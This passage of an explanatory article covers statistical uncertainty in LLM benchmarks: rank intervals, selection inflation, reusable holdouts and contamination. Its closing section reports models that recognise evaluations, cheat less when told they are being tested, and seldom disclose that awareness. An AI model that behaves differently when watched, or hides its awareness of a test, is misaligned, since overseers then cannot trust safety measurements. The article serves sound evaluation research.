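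Joint intervals can also leave most individual comparisons uncertain when the overall pattern is clear. In another analysis of the 1,000 requests, Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, chosen so that about 5% of the handled requests were wrong. gpt-6-luna then handled more requests in English than in 49 of the 50 other languages. English's lead over the average of those 50 was 16 points, with an interval from 4.9 to 27.7, but the joint intervals confirmed its lead over only one language. Someone who wants to claim that English has an average advantage should test that average, which is a single comparison and needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

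### Intervals for ranks

Leaderboards invite readers to look at positions, which have sampling errors of their own. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build an interval for each model's rank by counting significant differences. With M models and rank 1 as the best:

- the best rank a model could have is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better;
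- the worst rank it could have is M minus the number of models that are significantly worse.

If a model is significantly worse than two of 15 models and significantly better than eight, its rank interval runs from 3 to 7.

The tests need a correction, and its size depends on whether the intervals must cover one model's rank or all the models' ranks together. A marginal rank interval contains the true rank of one model, named in advance, at least 95% of the time. It requires a correction only across that model's own comparisons. Simultaneous rank intervals contain the true ranks of all the models together at least 95% of the time, and they require a correction across every ordered pair. With 15 models and Holm's method, the largest difference has to exceed 2.91 standard errors for a marginal interval and 3.49 for simultaneous ones.

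Marginal intervals suit a developer who wants to know where its own model stands. Anyone who picks the top model from a leaderboard and writes about it needs simultaneous intervals, because the ranking determined which interval they looked at. The July 2026 paper shows both types on two subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, and the simultaneous intervals are necessarily wider. The paper relies on proofs to establish their coverage.

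The choice of unit changed the ranks more visibly. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as independent, every model's rank interval contained just one position. When they used the 57 subjects as units, the intervals overlapped, and three models' intervals included fourth place. Using the 100 prompt wordings as units again gave clear-cut ranks, as did using a random 57 of those wordings, so the difference isn't due to the number of units. The models' relative strengths vary much more between subjects than between wordings.

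A significant difference may also be too small to matter. If users wouldn't notice a gap of less than two points, the tester can require a lead significantly greater than two points before counting one model as better. With that margin, rank intervals overlapped for every choice of unit.

Some leaderboards rank models by human votes between pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. That model assumes a single strength for each competitor, so it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A joint region around Bradley–Terry scores depends on the same assumption, because the model is fitted again to every resample. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) instead defines scores directly from the probabilities of winning, such as a model's average win rate against all the others, and derives simultaneous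 intervals for them.

### Which correction works on small suites

All these corrections start from single intervals, which can already be unreliable on small suites. In simulations for evalstats, Arawjo compared four ways to build intervals that jointly cover every pairwise difference among 3 to 20 models. Two of them, Bonferroni and Šidák, widened an interval already known to work on small samples, which for right-or-wrong results was the Bonett–Price interval. The third used a joint bootstrap to decide how much to widen the same interval. The fourth was a studentized max-T bootstrap.

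For right-or-wrong results on simulated suites where the models truly differed, the joint coverage was:

| Method | Average | Worst setting | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Šidák | 98.1% | 92.7% | 35.7 |
| Bonferroni | 97.5% | 91.3% | 37.5 |
| Joint bootstrap | 96.2% | 48.3% | 33.0 |
| Max-T bootstrap | 86.4% | 3.3% | 31.2 |

The joint bootstrap looks fine on average and reduces width by 7%, but a tester can't know in advance whether a suite is one of the bad settings. The collapses occurred on sparse or lopsided data. In one of Arawjo's scenarios, only the second of two models passes on 9% of items, and only the first passes on 0.1%. With 15 items, about 24% of suites will contain no disagreement between the models, and the bootstrap interval will have zero width. A comparison of 20 models has 190 pairs, so there are many chances for this to happen.

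Only right-or-wrong results had this problem. On continuous scores, the lowest coverage in any setting was between 91% and 92% for Šidák and both bootstraps. On ratings from 1 to 5, it was 89.7% for Šidák and max-T and 85.3% for the joint bootstrap. Simulation noise may partly explain a worst case near 90%, but not one of 48% or 3%.

Arawjo recommends Šidák below 100 items. The evidence for preferring it to the bootstrap methods is strong, but the evidence for preferring it to Bonferroni is weaker than it looks in the table. Šidák and Bonferroni widths should differ by at most half a percent, so something other than the correction must explain the 5% difference. At around 200 items, max-T came closer to its nominal level than Šidák did, which fits max-T's better reputation in fields with larger samples.

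### What a composite index should resample

A composite index combines several suites into one number, but the variance of that number still depends on all the suites' errors and their correlations. For an index with weights w_k, the variance is Σ w_k²s_k² if the suites' errors are uncorrelated, where s_k is the standard error of suite k. Each correlated pair of suites j and k adds 2w_jw_k times the covariance of their errors.

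If an index averages ten separate suites, each with a standard error of 2 points, the index has a standard error of 0.63 points. An analyst who noticed that the suites' scores rise together across models, and so assumed a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, would get 1.48, more than twice the correct figure.

The larger question is which source of variation the interval covers. Suppose each suite has 400 items and two models both score about 80%. Run-to-run noise is a quarter of the variance, the models' results on an item have a correlation of 0.5, and one model's lead over the other varies between suites with a standard deviation of 8 points. The 95% interval for its lead on the index could be any of these:

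| What varies | Half-width for the lead (points) | What the interval describes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.9 | These exact items |
| Items within each suite | 1.2 | New items for the same ten suites |
| Whole suites | 5.7 | An index built from ten other suites of the same kind |

All three are legitimate. If an index publishes "±1" without naming the source, the figure could be either of the first two. The last row of the table uses the t distribution because a plain bootstrap of only ten suites would give about 4.7 points, which is too narrow.

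The choice of weights can add uncertainty that none of these intervals include. With weights fixed in advance, the index is a single metric, and an interval of ±1.96 standard errors is enough. Readers who choose weights after seeing the scores can choose ones that favour a particular model. To cover every possible set of weights for ten suites, the interval must be widened to ±4.28 standard errors, the same factor used for the ellipsoid.

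## Whether intervals survive repeated use of the same suite

Developers often run the same suite on every checkpoint, prompt and release, and use the results to decide what to do next. Choosing index weights after seeing the scores is a small example of this. Such reuse can mislead in three ways. Reporting the best of several results inflates the score. Tuning a model or prompt on the suite fits it to those particular items. And every version is tested on the same sample of items, so a suite that is too easy for one version will usually be too easy for the next.

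The shared luck is the least harmful, and it helps with comparisons. Suppose twenty checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) each have a true accuracy of 70% on new tasks, and each takes the same 200 items. Every score has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the checkpoints tend to fail the same items, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 4.6 on separate suites. But the average of all twenty scores has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 0.7 on twenty separate suites. A developer can therefore track progress on an old suite fairly precisely and still misjudge the level by about the same few points every time. Each interval has its usual coverage, but when one misses the true accuracy, the others are more likely to miss it too.

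### The best of twenty checkpoints

Now suppose the developer reports only the highest of the twenty scores. The checkpoints are equally good, so the winner is simply the luckiest, and its score is too high by an average of

κ_K × s × √(1 − r)

Here, s is the standard error of one score, r is the correlation between the errors, and κ_K is the average maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (1.87 for K = 20).

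| Twenty equal checkpoints, 200 items | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation of the best score | 6.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Coverage of the winner's 95% interval | about 60% | about 89% |

The correlation helps because errors shared by all the checkpoints don't affect which one wins. A good 95% interval for one checkpoint lies entirely above the truth 2.5% of the time. The winner's interval does so whenever any of the twenty intervals does, so its coverage is about 0.975²⁰, or 60%. A larger suite doesn't improve coverage, because the inflation and the width of the interval shrink at the same rate. With 800 items, both fall by half.

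Real candidates usually differ in quality, which reduces the inflation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the best one. On a fresh set of items, the best candidate's measured gain is too high by (1 − h²) × σ × κ_K, where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured effects and h² is the share of that variance that comes from real differences. If the twenty checkpoints' true accuracies varied as much as the noise in their scores, h² would be 0.5 and σ would be 4.6 points, and the inflation would be 4.3 points instead of 6.1.

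An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean the developer made a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, distinguishes overstatement of the chosen option's value from regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. If twenty checkpoints are equally good, regret is zero whichever one the developer chooses, but the published score is still too high.

### Why bootstrapping only the winner doesn't help

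In the independent case, a typical winning checkpoint scores 76%. If the developer resamples that checkpoint's 200 results, the resampled scores centre on 76%, because the data include its lucky passes but omit the nineteen losing scores. No one could tell from these results alone whether the checkpoint was picked for its score or was the only candidate.

A better bootstrap repeats the selection. For each resample of the items, the developer recomputes all twenty scores and picks the winner again. The gap between that winner's resampled score and its score on the original items estimates the inflation. The resamples also show how often the winner changes.

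This correction is too small when the candidates are close. The twenty observed scores differ by chance, but the bootstrap treats those differences as real, so the leaders have fewer close rivals in the resamples than in the original test. With twenty equal checkpoints and independent errors, the estimated inflation averages 1.87 × 3.2/√2, or 4.3 points. Subtracting it leaves the winner's score about 1.8 points too high. The cause is the same kink that makes the bootstrap fail for maxima and absolute values.

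Testing the chosen checkpoint on 200 fresh items removes the inflation, so an ordinary interval works. Without fresh items, the developer can use joint intervals for all twenty checkpoints. These cover whichever checkpoint wins, but they extend about 3.0 standard errors on either side. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method whose intervals account for the selection, and lists top-ranked leaderboard models among its uses. It reports shorter intervals than existing approaches, with winners nearly as good as those from taking the top scores.

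### When the suite guides the tuning

Tuning adds a feedback loop, because each score influences the next candidate. Suppose a proposed prompt change lowers true accuracy by 2 points, and the measured effect has a standard error of 2 points. The developer keeps the change only if the measured effect is positive, which happens about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that the measured effects of kept changes are too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. These changes therefore appear to raise accuracy by about 1 point when they actually lower it by 2. When most proposals are harmful, a developer who keeps whatever improves the score mostly keeps harmful changes that scored well by chance.

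A deliberate version shows how bad this can get. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions that needs no ability at all. Take a suite of 1,000 yes-or-no questions that reports only a total score:

1. Submit 400 sets of random answers.
2. Reverse every set that scores below 50%, so that all 400 are slightly better than chance on these items.
3. Submit the majority answer to each question.

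The final submission scores about 69%, with an item bootstrap interval of roughly 66% to 72%, but its accuracy on new questions is 50%. No developer tunes a model this way on purpose, but developers who spend months keeping whatever raises the score can leak information about the items in the same way.

### SIREN: select on some items, score on others

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, proposed a protocol in May for reporting scores after a search over prompts or programs. They call it SIREN. The tuner works on its own pool of items, and the reporting begins only when the tuner has finished:

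1. Freeze the shortlist of K candidate prompts that the search produced.
2. Take a separate pool of n items and split it at random into two parts, ten times over.
3. In each split, use one part to score the candidates and turn the scores into weights. Candidate k gets a weight proportional to exp(s_k/τ), where s_k is its average score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best.
4. Score all the candidates on the other part, and take the weighted average using the weights from step 3.
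5. Average the results of the ten splits.
6. Bootstrap over items to get an interval.

Each split uses one part of the items to choose the weights and the other to compute the score, so lucky passes in the first part don't inflate the score in the second.

The last step is a multiplier bootstrap, which doesn't redraw items. The tester first calculates each item's contribution ψᵢ to the final estimate. An item contributes directly when it helps score the candidates, and indirectly when it shifts the weights. Each bootstrap draw then simulates an error of

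(1/n) Σ ζᵢ(ψᵢ − ψ̄)

where ψ̄ is the average contribution and the ζᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. An item keeps the same ζᵢ for every model and tuning budget, so the draws also give joint intervals for comparisons. In one test with five splits instead of ten, this took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 for resampling the items and redoing every split on each resample.

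The proof that the intervals work treats the finished search and the shortlist as fixed, so the intervals don't include the variation from running the tuner again and getting a different shortlist. The proof also assumes independent items that the tuner never saw, a large pool, and weights that change smoothly with the scores.

Three simulation studies checked the method, with 2,000 trials per setting. In the first, SIREN's nominal 95% intervals had between 93.9% and 95.9% coverage, with 100 to 2,000 items and 2 to 10 candidates. In the second, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights. It fell as low as 89.8% when the tester gave all the weight to the top candidate in each split and the two best candidates were close but not equal, because the winner then changes from split to split and the bootstrap misses the extra variation.

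The third study used 500 items to compare systems whose candidates were all equally good. Reporting the best candidate's score on the same items used to select it inflated the score by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. A system with 50 candidates beat an otherwise identical one with 3 in 94% of trials, purely because it had searched more. SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points for every number of candidates tested.

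The results on real benchmarks are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using random search and DSPy, a program that searches for good instructions and examples. The table shows how far, on average, the scores from three reporting methods differed from a common reference score.

| Suite and tuner | Best prompt, scored on the same items (points) | Best prompt in each split, scored on held-out items (points) | SIREN (points) |
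|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The reference in this comparison is SIREN's own weighted score, averaged over 100,000 random splits of the same data. SIREN's much closer match to it therefore shows little more than that an average over ten splits approximates an average over 100,000.

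The weights also make the reference a strange target for anyone who plans to use the best prompt. These experiments set τ to 1 and scores run from 0 to 1, so the weights are almost equal. If one prompt scores 40% and nine others score 30%, the best one gets 10.9% of the weight and the weighted score is 31.1%. With Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, after the shortest random search, the best prompt scored 32.4% on the same items and the winners chosen on each split averaged 32.3% on held-out items, but SIREN reported 21.3%. Reusing the items inflated the winner's score very little, and nearly all of the 11-point gap comes from averaging in worse prompts.

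The values in the second column of the table are only 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than those in the first. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. Selection inflation was a minor problem with 6 to 10 candidates and more than 1,100 items. The simulations are better evidence for SIREN than the benchmark results, and they suggest it matters most when the search is large and the pool of items is small.

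### The reusable holdout and confidence sequences

SIREN needs items that the tuner has never touched. A reusable holdout is for cases where developers keep coming back to the same ones. As Zhang and colleagues note, repeated queries to the same validation data can destroy an interval's nominal guarantee unless the protocol controls how much information leaks out. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, control the leak with a server that keeps the holdout items private:

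1. The developer submits a model, and the server scores it on both the public training items and the private holdout.
2. If the two scores agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, the server returns the training score, which tells the developer almost nothing new about the holdout.
3. If they disagree, the server returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
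4. When the budget runs out, the server stops answering.

With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value for new items, even if each question depends on all the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of times the developer can be caught overfitting grows only about as the square of that size. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, the tolerance for a few hundred items is too wide to be useful. Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler but has a weaker guarantee. The server announces a new best score only if it beats the old one by a clear margin, which keeps the leading score accurate but doesn't ensure accurate scores for the other submissions.

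Confidence sequences solve a different problem, which is checking results as they come in. Suppose a tester looks at an ordinary 95% interval ten times, at equal steps, while running more items on one model. All ten intervals contain the true value only about 81% of the time, so a tester who stops as soon as the interval excludes some threshold will raise too many false alarms. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value together at least 95% of the time, however long the test runs and whatever rule the tester uses to stop. For independent items scored between 0 and 1, one standard version extends

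√((n + η) × ln((n + η)/(0.0025η))) / (2n)

either side of the average after n items. The tester fixes η in advance to decide where the sequence is tightest. With η = 100 and 400 items, that is 7.7 points, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary interval at 50% accuracy.

A confidence sequence stays valid while a tester keeps adding new items, provided the developer doesn't change the model in response to old ones. A developer who has tuned the model on the first 400 items, for example, needs to start a new sequence on items drawn after the tuning ended.

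### From image benchmarks to language models

The worst cases might be rare in practice, as the history of image recognition suggests. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for about a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' rankings stayed largely the same. Gains on the old test sets came with even larger gains on the new ones, which is evidence against tuning as the cause of the drop, because tuning should have made the newest models lose the most accuracy.

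The more likely explanation is that the new images were somewhat harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had selected its images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that the rankings held up partly because classifiers make very similar mistakes. Correlated mistakes also cut the inflation from 6.1 to 2.7 points in the checkpoint example.

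Even so, this history gives more reason to trust rankings than intervals. For a model with 75% accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images, a bootstrap interval extends about 0.4 percentage points on either side, so an 11-point drop falls far outside it.

There are two reasons to expect worse for language models, and the first is selection on a larger scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two models' answers, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 2.0 standard errors too high. A bootstrap of the votes for the published model couldn't reveal this bias, because it doesn't include the votes for the other 26.

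The other reason is contamination, which means that test items or their answers were in the training data. The image classifiers in those replications learned mostly from designated training sets, but language models learn from huge collections of web text, where published benchmarks also end up. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, and the model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It never did so on a newer benchmark, published after the model. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of real software bugs, after finding that the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. However, METR's simple checks on its public tasks found no sign of memorisation.

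Suppose a model can solve 60% of unseen items but has memorised the answers to a random 20% of the suite. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. On 1,000 items the bootstrap interval is about 65% to 71%, and adding items from the same contaminated source would only narrow it around 68%. Unlike a suite that is too easy for everyone, contamination can change how models rank, because one developer's training data may include the suite and another's may not. The reusable holdout can't correct for contamination either, because it requires the server to keep the items private from the start.

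### Models that recognise a test

New and private items prevent memorisation, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour as a result. This may matter little for capability scores, but safety metrics are usually meant to measure how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, and a suite of tests that the model recognises contains no observations of that behaviour.

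*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

If a tester makes 1,000 independent runs and sees no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. But if in 96% of those runs the model considered that it might be in a test, only 40 runs remain, and zero failures in 40 gives a bound of 7.2%. Even that bound is optimistic for ordinary use, because the 40 runs come from scenarios that happened not to prompt that thought, and those scenarios may not resemble real work.

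There is less evidence that models act on the possibility of being tested than that they consider it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If a suite were always as obviously a test as the task with that line, 1,000 runs of Fable 5.2 would produce an interval of about 5.6% to 8.8%, and a million runs would narrow it around 7%, but neither interval would include the 34% rate measured without the line.

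Discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested doesn't remove every run in which it recognized the test, because models often don't mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The model's predecessor had identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%. Examining a model's internal activations helps somewhat. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that simple classifiers trained on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could separate test prompts from real ones.

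cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's analysis linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so a reader can't correct the score.

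A tester can measure part of the effect by running the same items with and without a cue that reveals the test, and bootstrapping the paired difference. That interval is valid for the effect of the cue, but it doesn't give the rate in real use, because the model may also recognise the version without the cue as a test. Estimating that rate requires a sample of real use, or tests that the model can't tell apart from it.
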